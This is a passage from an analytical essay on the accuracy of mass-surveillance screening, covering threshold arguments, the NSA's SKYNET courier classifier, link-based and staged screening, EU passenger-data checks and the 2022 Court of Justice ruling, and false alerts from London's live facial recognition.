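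Pollanen doesn't estimate how many matches a real target would have. The paper gives a formula for how sensitivity might decline as the threshold rises, but no values to put into it, because they would differ between applications. Pollanen accepts that under this formula precision approaches 100 per cent as the threshold rises, but considers this mainly of theoretical interest because the system would then flag hardly anyone. That is true if targets look much like everyone else, but the table shows that it need not be if they stand out clearly.

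The main argument against thresholds is that if an agency keeps adding indicators, innocent people will eventually reach any fixed threshold in large numbers. With 2,000 indicators, the average rises to 10 matches, and about 83,000 innocent people in every million would have 15 or more. Pollanen calculates that if the number of indicators doubles every year, doubling the threshold delays failure by only one year.

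But an agency could raise the threshold every time it added data. With 2,000 indicators and a threshold of 30, still three times the average, the system would flag only one innocent person in four million. Pollanen objects that this would require the monitored population to grow impossibly fast, but that seems to be a mistake. The quantity that grows so fast in Pollanen's theorem is the largest population the system could screen before false alarms became likely, so its growth is an advantage.

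Correlated indicators are a better reason to doubt that thresholds will help. The Poisson formula assumes that one match does not make another more likely, but a person who works near one crime scene probably passes several others. Matches then come in clusters, and more innocent people reach high totals than the formula predicts. Pollanen roughly estimates that 10,000 location cells in a city might provide only as much independent information as 64. Raising the threshold would then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests, and the remaining ones would fall mostly on people who live or work in heavily monitored places.

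Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system. The paper also uses a strict standard, under which a system is unreliable if it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. Almost any test of a large population would fail that standard. The calculation still shows that a large number of coincidences can be weak evidence when there were many opportunities for coincidence. Whether a particular system can overcome this problem depends on how much its targets' behaviour differs from other people's, and nobody has published a measurement of that difference for terrorists.

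### Targets who change their behaviour

Jonas and Harper argue that searching for anomalies could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists can defeat it by acting as normally as possible. The September 2001 hijackers made little effort to hide and still looked fairly ordinary. They had bank accounts, driving licences and email addresses, and one was listed in the San Diego phone book.

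The designers of Total Information Awareness concluded from the September 11 attacks that software could look for unknown terrorists by their patterns of behaviour. The National Academies note that, in retrospect, several of the hijackers' actions looked like warning signs. They took flying lessons but had little interest in take-off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, and received deposits from abroad. Software that looked for this combination might have found them, but it might also miss a later group that bought return tickets.

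Taipale sees attempts to avoid detection as an opportunity, because they make a plot more difficult, create more chances for error and may be noticeable themselves. When British forces set up a roadblock against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it. Israeli checkpoints often have a second team that watches the surrounding crowd for the same reason.

These examples come from places where the threat was unusually high and soldiers could stop a suspicious driver at once. In a national database, avoidance is one more indicator with its own false positives. Someone who frequently changes SIM cards might fear surveillance or might be looking for cheaper calls. The indicator's usefulness depends on how many innocent people show it.

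The National Research Council expected terrorists to evade some methods but thought that other patterns would be difficult to hide, so an agency that used a variety of methods would be harder to fool. Keeping the methods secret would also help, though the council acknowledged that secrecy conflicts with the public's right to know what its government is doing. A system that did well on last year's data would still need constant retesting, because the people it looks for may have changed their habits.

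### SKYNET

The most detailed public evidence on how well pattern-based search works on a real population comes from SKYNET, an NSA programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. Its analysts described their experiments in *SKYNET*, a top-secret slide presentation dated 5 June 2012. Snowden leaked it, and The Intercept published all twenty pages under the same title in 2015.

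The analysts started with the phones of a few known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for other people who used their phones in similar ways. They deliberately did no contact chaining, so a person could score highly without ever having been in touch with a suspect. They had metadata on about 55 million "selectors" (phone identifiers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. One person can have several phones, so this isn't the same as 55 million people. For each selector, the software calculated 80 features of the user's behaviour, including the number of different phone masts the phone had connected to. The mast counts showed that couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis.

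The training set contained just seven known couriers. To test the method, the analysts removed one courier at a time, trained the software on the other six and checked how highly it scored the one they had left out. They compared these scores with those of 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, which they assumed were all innocent. That assumption was reasonable because couriers are so rare. They then set the threshold so that the software missed half the couriers, and counted how many of the random selectors it flagged.

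Their first method averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average. It flagged 20 per cent of the random selectors, which made it useless for a search of millions. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.18 per cent. To get more examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training set lowered the rate to 0.008 per cent.

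| Method | False-positive rate at 50% sensitivity | Flagged among 100,000 random selectors | Implied false alarms among 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist* also gives 99,000 for the middle row. Some commentators applied the lower rate to Pakistan's entire population and got about 15,000, but the NSA scored only the 55 million selectors.

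The best result is close to the first case Rudmin imagined for the NSA six years earlier. At that accuracy, an alert would multiply the odds that a selector belonged to a courier by about 6,000, but most alerts would almost certainly still be false. If the data included 100 couriers, the software would find 50 of them and raise 4,400 false alarms, a precision of about 1 per cent. Half the alerts would be correct only if the data included 8,800 couriers.

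The reported rates are also very uncertain. With seven couriers, catching one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 14 percentage points. A test that caught four of the seven would be compatible with a true sensitivity from about 18 to 90 per cent. The false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent is based on eight selectors. On another measure, which gives a higher score when the software places a known courier near the very top of the ranking, the extra examples made the results slightly worse.

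Patrick Ball, a data scientist, made similar criticisms in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*. He called random forests a good method but said that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its testing inadequate. The extra examples were also weak because the analysts chose them partly for their travel patterns and then trained software to recognise travel patterns. Some may have been frequent travellers who merely appeared in a report about couriers. The National Research Council had warned in 2008 that enlarging a training set with people less closely linked to terrorism would lead to more false positives.

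The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million selectors and looked at the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, whereas a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one. It was monitoring six of the top 100, 46 times as many as chance would produce. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and it suggests that the software found something relevant. But the NSA monitors people for many reasons, so these were not necessarily couriers. Some might also have been among the extra examples the software had already learned from.

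Among the selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militant groups may travel to the same places as a courier and use a phone in much the same way, so metadata alone gives software little basis for telling them apart.

The Ars Technica article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* connected these error rates with killings by the United States. It quoted a former director of the NSA and CIA as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and suggested that many of the dead may have been innocent. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, disputed both this account and The Intercept's.

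The sceptics have the stronger argument. The analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. Nothing in the slides shows that the NSA selected anyone for attack on the basis of a SKYNET score alone, or that it treated a high score as more than a reason to look further. The former director's remark shows that metadata played some part in decisions to kill, which is a serious concern in itself, but metadata can also come from tracking the phone of someone an agency has already identified by other means. As Popular Science pointed out, the public doesn't know whether the NSA later improved the software, abandoned it or used it.

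## Screening in stages and using links between people

Most of the published calculations describe a system that tests everybody once and sorts them into suspects and non-suspects. In 2003 Jensen and colleagues, three computer scientists whose research DARPA helped to fund, argued that this model is too naive to inform public debate. They thought a better design could do much more than the critics assumed. They stressed that they were neither defending nor criticising any particular project.

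### What the critics assume

The critics' calculations assume that learning something about one person reveals nothing about anyone else. Doctors, by contrast, ask about a patient's relatives when they suspect a genetic disorder, and about the people the patient has met when they suspect an infection. Jensen and colleagues noticed that critics of Total Information Awareness nearly always worried about records that connect people, such as emails and payments, but left those connections out of their calculations. Slides by Jensen, published by the digital-rights group EFF, quote a DARPA official, Ted Senator, who described the task as assembling "dangerous needles in stacks of needle pieces". A single record may look harmless until an analyst sees which other people and events it connects to.

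Most practical software gives each person a score, not the yes-or-no answer that critics tend to assume, and the agency chooses the threshold above which it will investigate. Scores do not remove the problem of a low base rate, but they retain information that a yes-or-no answer loses. For example, a person just below the threshold might deserve attention if several of their contacts are also just below it.

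To use that information, the system has to revise its first results, whereas the critics assume that it runs once and never corrects its mistakes.

### The 2003 simulation

Jensen and colleagues tested these ideas on an artificial population of 1,000 groups of five people. Each group had a 2 per cent chance of consisting entirely of targets, so a typical run contained about 20 such groups, or 100 targets among 5,000 people. They chose groups of five because most of the September 2001 hijacking teams were that size. The software had no data on who belonged to which group.

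Each person had four outgoing links, which could represent phone calls, payments or a shared address. On average, half of these links went to members of the same group and the rest went to random outsiders. Since people also received links from others, a typical person had about seven contacts, three inside the group and four outside.

In the first pass, everyone received a random score from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for innocent people and 1.5 for targets. The two curves overlapped enough that about one innocent person in 15 scored higher than the average target.

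The second pass replaced each person's score with the average of their own score and those of their contacts:

new score = (own score + sum of contacts' scores) ÷ (1 + number of contacts)

Averaging a person's score with those of their contacts usually lowers the score of an innocent person who scored high by chance, because their contacts have ordinary scores, and raises the score of a target who scored low by chance, because a few of their contacts are high-scoring accomplices. Averaging also dilutes targets' scores, because about half of their contacts are innocent, but it reduces random variation even more. For a target with three accomplices and four innocent contacts, the expected score falls from 1.5 to 0.75, while the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.35. The distance between targets and innocent people therefore grows from 1.5 to about 2.1 standard deviations.

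The second pass did better than the first at every threshold. Jensen and colleagues summarised accuracy as the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target will score higher than a randomly chosen innocent person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose when more of the links stayed inside the group and when the first pass was better. The number of links mattered most when few of them stayed inside the group.

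They did not report precision, but their settings allow a rough estimate. At a threshold that catches half the targets, the first pass would produce 50 correct alerts and about 330 false ones, a precision of 13 per cent. The second pass would cut the false alarms to roughly 100 and raise precision to about a third.

However, targets were 2,000 times as common in the simulation as in Taipale's example, where 1 person in 100,000 is a terrorist. At that base rate, the same second pass would find about one target in every 4,000 alerts. Using links makes a weak test several times better, far short of the thousands-fold improvement needed for something this rare. The method would have to start with a far more accurate first pass or a much smaller population.

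### Full records on a tenth of the population

Critics had also objected that Total Information Awareness would need an enormous central database. Jensen and colleagues therefore tried a variant that collected data in steps. The system first scored everyone using basic information. It then gathered links only for the 2 per cent of people with the highest scores, and then for those people's contacts. Everyone else kept their original score.

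This system had complete records on only about 10 per cent of the population. It was less accurate than the version with everyone's links, but Jensen and colleagues still considered its accuracy moderately high. They compared the process to a criminal investigation that follows phone calls or payments from one person to the next.

Ten per cent of the US population would be 30 million people, although an agency that began with fewer than 2 per cent would need fewer full records. The variant improves privacy by reducing how much an agency must know about most people, but it still depends on bulk data because the first pass needs some information about everyone.

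### Taipale's staged screening

Taipale brought this argument to policymakers in his 2007 testimony. He said the 299,997 false alarms in his example were a reason to reject data mining only if the system stopped after one test and everyone it flagged suffered consequences. In the systems he had in mind, the results of each stage are used to choose who gets a closer look at the next, and most people are ruled out early.

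Taipale illustrated this with the shared frequent-flyer number. The software would search all frequent-flyer accounts for those that more than one person used. It would then check whether any of the users had a connection to suspected terrorists, such as a phone number that suspects had used before. Investigators would examine only the few remaining accounts more intrusively, with a court's permission if the law required it. The early stages could use records without names, so an agency would not need to identify the people it ruled out.

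In Taipale's example, the first test flags 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people. A second test might be a search of further records or a review by a human analyst or, more recently, a language model. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the terrorists who reach it. The precision of the final list then depends on how many of the innocent people it also flags.

| Innocent people flagged again | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
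|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,697 | 3,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,697 | 30,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 2,697 | 149,999 | 2% |

At 1 per cent, staged screening narrows 300 million people to about 5,700, nearly half of them terrorists, and misses about 300 of the 3,000 terrorists. The second test has a likelihood ratio of 90, so a positive result raises the odds that a person is a terrorist from about 1:100 to nearly even.

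At 50 per cent, the second test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, so it raises precision from 1 per cent to just under 2 per cent.

### Why the stages must make different mistakes

The false-positive rate in this table is the rate among people already flagged by the first test, which may be much higher than the rate among the general public. Suppose the first test looks for trips to a conflict zone and the second looks for phone calls to people there. The second test might flag only 1 per cent of the public, but it could easily flag half of the innocent people who reach it, because aid workers, reporters and people with relatives in the region often make both the trips and the calls.

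The errors of the two tests are then correlated, so multiplying their false-positive rates underestimates the combined rate, just as it does for combinations of suspicious acts. If one test flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people and a second, independent test flags 1 per cent, both tests will flag 1 innocent person in 100,000. But if the second test flags half of the innocent people flagged by the first, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times higher.

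For example, another test of travel patterns, however sophisticated, would probably flag the journalist who scored so highly in the SKYNET experiment again, whereas a check on his employer would clear him at once. A useful later stage therefore needs a different kind of information, which is often more private or takes more work to obtain. That is one reason for leaving it until later. Evaluators also have to test a second stage on people the first stage flagged, because a trial on random members of the public could make it look much better than it is.

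Extra stages can also lose targets, since each one will wrongly clear a few. Taipale's answer is to combine pattern-based search with contact chaining. Once investigators confirm that someone is a terrorist, they can check that person's contacts, including any whom an earlier stage cleared.

Ted Senator, in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), describes the model on which Taipale based much of this argument. The model starts with a high-risk group that makes up 5 per cent of the population and is ten times as likely to contain terrorists. It then applies two independent screening stages, with accuracies of 99 and 99.9 per cent, and searches for links between people. Senator reports that such a system would detect almost all terrorist groups of reasonable size.

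In Taipale's population of 300 million, the high-risk group would have 15 million members. If "ten times" means ten times the average rate, the group would include 1,500 of the 3,000 terrorists. After both stages, about 1,480 terrorists and only 150 innocent people would remain, a precision of 91 per cent. The other 1,500 terrorists would never be screened. But if terrorists worked in cells of five, and each member had an independent 50 per cent chance of being in the high-risk group, the system would flag at least one member of about 97 per cent of the cells. Investigators could then look for the others among the flagged member's contacts.

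These results also depend on the stages making independent errors. If the second stage flagged half of the innocent people who reached it, there would be 75,000 false alarms and precision would fall to about 2 per cent. Senator recognises that layers of security work best when their errors are uncorrelated, but this is only an assumption in the model.

An agency would also need a way to choose the high-risk group. Senator suggests people who already appear in police or intelligence databases. He points out that airline passengers would not qualify, because there is no reason to think they are more dangerous than people who don't fly. On this reading, the model works best when an agency already has grounds for suspicion, and Jonas and Harper also recommend starting from such grounds.

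### Lone attackers, innocent groups and hidden links

Jensen and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their design. The most obvious is that it assumes terrorists work in groups and have links to one another. They wrote that it would have almost no advantage over the simple model against a lone attacker.

The averaging step would make lone attackers harder to detect. A lone attacker with an expected score of 1.5 and seven innocent contacts would have an expected second-pass score of about 0.19. At the threshold that catches half of the targets who work in groups, the system would flag such a person about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the first pass. An agency could investigate people who scored highly on either pass, but this would bring back many of the false alarms that averaging had removed.

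The same problem affects a more informal version of the argument. In another of the slides published by the EFF, Jensen suggests that investigators could eventually recognise a false alarm because the person remains unconnected to any other suspected terrorist activity. This is sensible if terrorists work together, but it would also lead investigators to clear someone planning an attack alone. Senator calls the lone attacker the most serious objection to data mining for security and recommends other defences, such as tighter controls on dangerous materials.

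Innocent people also form groups. The simulation gave each innocent person a separate random score, so it was very unlikely that five innocent people who knew one another would all score highly. Jensen and colleagues admitted that this assumption was "almost certainly false" in many cases. Family members may visit the same country, send money to the same village and live at the same address. If the first test flags one of them, it may flag the others too, and averaging their scores would reinforce the error.

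If members of an innocent group share habits that give them all high scores, the base-rate problem could return at the level of groups. Suppose a country of 300 million people consists of 60 million groups of five, 600 of which are terrorist cells. If only one innocent group in 1,000 scored high in this way, there would be about 60,000 such groups, or 100 for every cell. Jensen and colleagues concluded that the first pass should use only characteristics unrelated to who knows whom. That rules out many characteristics, because people tend to associate with others of similar religion, origin, occupation and income.

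Terrorists can also hide their links. They can avoid calling, emailing or paying one another, or use false identities so that their links appear to belong to several people. They can contact many innocent people to disguise the few contacts that matter. Jensen and colleagues therefore wanted the system to rely on records that people find hard to avoid creating, even when they know an agency is watching. Shared addresses may be harder to avoid than phone calls, but a careful group could avoid those as well.

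### Tests on simulated and real networks

Simulations can make links look more useful than they are. *Monitoring Business Activity* (Provost and Macskassy, 2006), a report for the US Air Force, describes software that spread suspicion from known suspects to their associates in a simulated world of terrorists and ordinary people. At first the software found every suspicious person, so the simulator's designers changed the simulator. After that, its success varied with the amount of error in the data and how much of the network was visible to the software.

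Banks screen for money laundering in stages. Software looks for signs of it, and analysts then investigate the alerts. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites statistics showing that about 95 per cent of the automatic alerts are false and that most suspicious activity still goes undetected. Money laundering is much more common than terrorism, and banks have many more past cases to learn from.

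Australia's financial intelligence agency worked on a system that uses links between people and businesses to detect money laundering, described in *Detection of money laundering groups using supervised learning in networks* (Savage, Wang and colleagues, 2016). The network contains 20.9 million people and businesses that sent or received international transfers or made large cash deposits in 2012. When someone makes a new transaction, the software gathers the parties up to three links away and assesses them as a group. If one of them has dealt with more than 40 others, the software generally ignores that party's other contacts, so that two customers of the same large company don't appear to be associates.

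Savage and colleagues report a low rate of false positives, but they counted a group as suspicious if it contained someone the authorities had previously suspected of money laundering. The test therefore measured how well the software's results matched earlier suspicions, some of which may have been wrong. This is a common problem in the field. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes money-laundering labels as so scarce and subjective that learning from them is almost infeasible.

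*GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison, testing 29 methods on ten real networks where the correct answers were known. The table shows how one of the best methods, a set of decision trees, scored with and without information about each account's neighbours. The scores are precision averaged over many thresholds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Network | What the software looks for | Base rate | Score without links | Score with links |
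|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Social | Abnormal social media accounts | 3.0% | 17 | 97 |
| Tolokers | Fraudulent workers on a crowdsourcing site | 21.8% | 40 | 54 |
| T-Finance | Fraudulent users of a financial network | 4.6% | 83 | 90 |
| Elliptic | Illicit entities in Bitcoin payments | 9.8% | 77 | 78 |
| Reddit | Abnormal accounts | 3.3% | 6 | 5 |
| DGraph-Fin | Borrowers with overdue loans | 1.3% | 3 | 4 |

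Links made a very large difference in one network and almost none in some others, which supports the warning by Jensen and colleagues that the method works only if targets tend to be linked to each other. All the methods did badly on the loan data, where borrowers had very few links and those with overdue loans looked almost the same as everyone else. A search for careful terrorists might face both difficulties, with a base rate more than a thousand times lower.

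Tang and colleagues also tried averaging each account's score with those of its neighbours, much like the second pass in the 2003 simulation. When the software had only 100 labelled examples to learn from, this raised its average score across the ten networks from 37.5 to 38.9. With more examples, the gain was not significant. The large improvements in the table came from giving the software the neighbours' characteristics and having it learn from labelled cases how to use them, but an agency looking for terrorists has very few such cases.

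There appears to be no public test of staged or link-based screening for terrorists on real data. The closest figure in Taipale's testimony concerns a hijacker profile that a federal court considered in 1971. Of the people airport staff selected for intrusive searches using the profile, 6 per cent were armed. That precision is much higher than in most of the hypothetical examples, but carrying a weapon is more common than planning a hijacking, and a search shows within minutes whether someone is armed.

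Individual success stories are hard to interpret. After the same Senate hearing, Jim Harper (2007) responded to an account of a man who took part in a car bombing in Iraq after US border officials had turned him away. Harper pointed out that it was unclear whether a pattern-based risk score had led officials to refuse the man entry, since they might have just reviewed existing records about him.

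Taipale acknowledged that only research on real detection systems could show whether screening in stages reduces false alarms and harm to privacy to an acceptable level. Two years later, Senator wrote that data mining had not yet produced patterns that could predict terrorism, and agreed with Jonas and Harper that such patterns were unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening. Senator thought the patterns might help analysts search among people already under suspicion, but considered it more important to follow connections from known suspects.

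## Matching travellers, faces and number plates against lists

Watchlist matching starts with people already under suspicion, as Jonas and Harper thought a search should. The software checks flight bookings and camera images for these people, their documents or their vehicles. A target here is a person or thing that the authorities are actually seeking at that moment.

### Identity errors and list errors

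An official checking a watchlist alert only has to establish identity, for example whether this traveller is the same Hans Müller as the one on the list. The official can usually do this in minutes with a passport or a second look at a photograph. In a pattern-based search, an investigator may need months to find out whether a flagged stranger is dangerous, and may never be sure. Because watchlist alerts are easier to check, agencies can count the false alarms, and several publish the results.

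Missed targets are harder to count than false alarms. A wanted person who flies on a false passport triggers no alert, so nobody knows how many get through. Testers can estimate a camera's miss rate by adding volunteers' faces to the list and having them walk past the camera, but they can't easily do the same for forged documents.

An alert can also be wrong when the software matches the number plate correctly. Suppose a driver reports a car stolen and gets it back, but nobody takes the plate off the list. The police then stop the car's owner. Better software would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the list.

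Longer lists produce more false alarms. The software compares every passer-by with every entry, so if *q* is the chance that a single comparison produces a false match and *N* is the number of entries, the false-positive rate is roughly

*f* ≈ *N* × *q*

as long as the result is small. The rate of 1 in 57,000 that the National Physical Laboratory measured with 1,800 faces works out at about one false match in 100 million comparisons. With 18,000 faces on the list and the same settings, the software would flag about one innocent person in 5,700.

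### Air passengers in the European Union

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the authorities a passenger name record (PNR) for everyone who flies into or out of the Union. The record comes from the booking and includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. According to the European Commission (2020), it arrives 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives officials time to act.

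Each country has a Passenger Information Unit that runs two automated checks on these records. One is watchlist matching, which compares them with police databases of people and objects sought. The other is a pattern-based search using preset criteria, which are rules people write in advance to flag bookings with features that officials associate with smuggling, trafficking or terrorism. Some countries test new rules on past bookings and drop those that produce alerts about matters the directive doesn't cover. An official must review every alert from either check before the unit passes it to the police or customs.

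The first results were poor. According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), the German system produced 111,588 hits in 2019, and only 1,960 of them, or 1.8 per cent, remained after review. Many errors arose because different people had similarly spelled names, and bookings often gave no date of birth to tell them apart.

Austria did worse. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, reports that by mid-May 2019 the country's new unit had received 7.6 million records and was getting about 490 hits a day. It had confirmed 51 hits, or one in every 700 to 1,000, depending on whether the count of hits began in February or March.

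The group presents these figures as a real example of the argument from false alarms, and says the problem "cannot be avoided, even with improved accuracy". This is wrong in general, like Rudmin's claim that detection is logically impossible, and especially wrong for names. A date of birth in every booking would probably remove most of the false alarms caused by namesakes, whereas no comparable detail would reveal whether a stranger is planning an attack.

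### The Court of Justice's 2022 ruling

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged the country's law on passenger data, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the EU directive on passenger data but interpreted it narrowly.

The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review had found the automated result to be incorrect for "at least five out of six" of the people identified. Precision was therefore at most 17 per cent. The Court's figure comes from a Commission working document and combines the database check with the preset criteria, so it does not show which was less accurate. Some of the rejected alerts may also have identified the right person, because the Commission says that some countries tell their units not to forward hits for offences too minor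 to fall under the directive.

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, from a network of digital-rights groups, argued that the figure should be enough on its own to show that automated analysis is unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. The Court disagreed, holding that false positives and false negatives limit the system's suitability but do not make it unsuitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk.

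The Court was right that low precision does not make a system useless. But it added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows, so its conclusion holds only if the reviewers do that check well.

It therefore required reviewers to examine each alert individually, using objective criteria, and to keep records of their work. They may pass on a passenger's details only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result, and they may not base any decision that significantly affects a passenger on the automated result alone.

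The ruling also says that units may compare passengers only with lists of people and objects that are sought or under alert. The Court feared that access to other databases, including those of intelligence agencies, would allow "data mining" and detailed profiles of people who had merely booked a flight. Preset criteria must consider circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and units must revise them regularly to reduce false positives. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court also wanted data protection officers and supervisory authorities to have access to the criteria.

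The Court ruled out "self-learning systems" that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each one, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court was also concerned that people might be unable to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger. Without that explanation, a reviewer could not check the system's reasoning and the passenger could not contest it in court.

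This seems to allow a model that learns from past bookings and then stays fixed until officials approve a new version, since such a model does not change itself. The concern about opacity would still apply if nobody could explain the model's results.

According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the Commission had defended the system by arguing that only a small fraction of passengers' data reached the police, so the screening picked out high-risk travellers without burdening innocent ones. That fraction excludes passengers whom the system flagged but reviewers cleared. The Court observed that a false alert leads officials to analyse a passenger's data closely, and it described the whole system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance.

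### Germany's figures and the estimate of 500,000 false positives

More recent figures come from two replies by the German government (Bundesregierung) to questions in parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The government grouped repeated hits on the same passenger and flight into one case, which the table counts as one alert. Frequent flyers count as a new passenger each time they fly.

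| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Alerts from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Alerts from preset patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Alerts confirmed by reviewers | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of alerts confirmed | 42% | 41% |
| Listed people found at the airport | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Of these, listed for arrest | 1,525 | 1,556 |

The share of alerts confirmed on review has risen from under 2 per cent in 2019 to about 41 per cent. Some of the increase may be due to a change in counting, since the older figure counts hits and the newer ones count cases. Another likely reason is that three-quarters of the confirmed alerts in 2025 concerned wanted objects. For air travel these are presumably mostly lost or stolen identity documents, and a document number identifies a passport much more reliably than a name identifies a person.

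Critics of the directive have estimated that screening 500 million passengers a year would produce 500,000 false positives even if it were 99.9 per cent accurate. Their assumed error rate of 0.1 per cent is close to what Germany has since measured. German reviewers rejected 146,636 alerts in 2025, or 0.083 per cent of passengers, which would amount to about 415,000 false alarms among 500 million passengers. Austria's early error rate was higher, with hits on about half a per cent of all records, nearly all of them wrong.

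However, the estimate reveals little about precision or what happens to the people flagged. Confirmed alerts are fairly common in Germany, at about one for every 1,800 passengers, because the databases cover stolen documents and ordinary fugitives as well as terrorists. A false-positive rate close to 0.1 per cent therefore gives a precision of 41 per cent there, compared with 1 per cent in Taipale's search for terrorists. The higher precision does not show that the system is good at finding terrorists. Only about one alert in 160 led officials to someone listed for arrest, and the government doesn't say how many of those cases involved terrorism.

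Officials probably dismissed most of the 146,636 false alarms without the passengers hearing about them. The passengers lost some privacy, and the state paid for the reviewers' time. The German unit has 100 posts, so it handles roughly 2,500 alerts per post each year, or about ten per working day.

Alerts are right much more often once reviewers have confirmed them. In 2025 reviewers passed on about 24,000 alerts that did not concern objects, and border and customs officers found the listed person in 12,819 of those cases. The members of parliament who asked for the figures pointed out that many people book a flight but never board it, so the other cases were not necessarily mistakes.

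The preset patterns are closest to what critics of pattern-based search object to, but they produced only 2 per cent of the alerts. In October 2025 there were 83 patterns, of which 53 were for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the federal criminal police. They had been in use for between a few days and nearly four years. Together they flagged about one passenger in 38,000. Even if every alert were false, the false-positive rate would be under 0.003 per cent, lower than in the best of the SKYNET experiments. But the government doesn't publish the share of pattern alerts that reviewers confirm, and nobody knows how many smugglers or terrorists the patterns miss.

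### Live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of people in a public place and software compares them with a watchlist. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

Most alerts in the first British trials were wrong. The share was about 92 per cent when South Wales Police used the technology at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and the University of Essex academics put it at 81 per cent for the London trials they reviewed. South West Londoner reports that the share of false alerts at the Metropolitan Police has since fallen, from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure is exactly seven in eight and could come from very few alerts, whereas the 2025 figure is based on much more use of the technology.

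The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time and produced ten false alerts. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force gave its false-alert rate as 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned.

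A smaller trial shows that this rate is a poor guide to precision. In *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch reports the results of a British Transport Police pilot that scanned over 330,000 faces.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of all alerts |
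|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | About 0.6% |
| British Transport Police pilot, 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The two systems flagged innocent people at the same rate, about one in 300,000, but nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct, whereas the station cameras produced only one alert, which was false. If the station cameras had led to arrests at the same rate as the Metropolitan Police's, there would have been about 100. Perhaps few people on the list passed through the stations, or the software failed to recognise them. Either would be a good reason to doubt that the pilot was worthwhile, but the result is not evidence that the software often mistakes innocent people for wanted ones.

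The London figures also show that a search can work even when its targets are rare. Police made roughly one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned, but the false-positive rate was about a hundred times lower than the arrest rate, which is low enough under Bayes' rule for most alerts to be correct. This was possible because the police already had photographs of the people they wanted.

The Metropolitan Police has since tried fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. At the rate in the title, that implies about 100 hours of operation. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier, but comparing one area across two years cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

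Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were black. The force said in its annual report, quoted by the BBC, that the sample was very small and that the imbalances it had observed were not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If the share was 40 per cent and the software treated everyone alike, the chance of eight or more of the ten errors falling on black people would be only about 1 in 80. If it was half, the chance would be about 1 in 18, which is above the usual threshold for significance. Ten errors are too few to measure the size of any bias, but the imbalance is a reason to investigate further.

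As the errors have become rarer, critics have relied more on objections that would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch (2025) responded to the London figures by calling the scanning of over three million people alarming and denying that the police were using the cameras to find serious criminals.

### Number plates in Roseville

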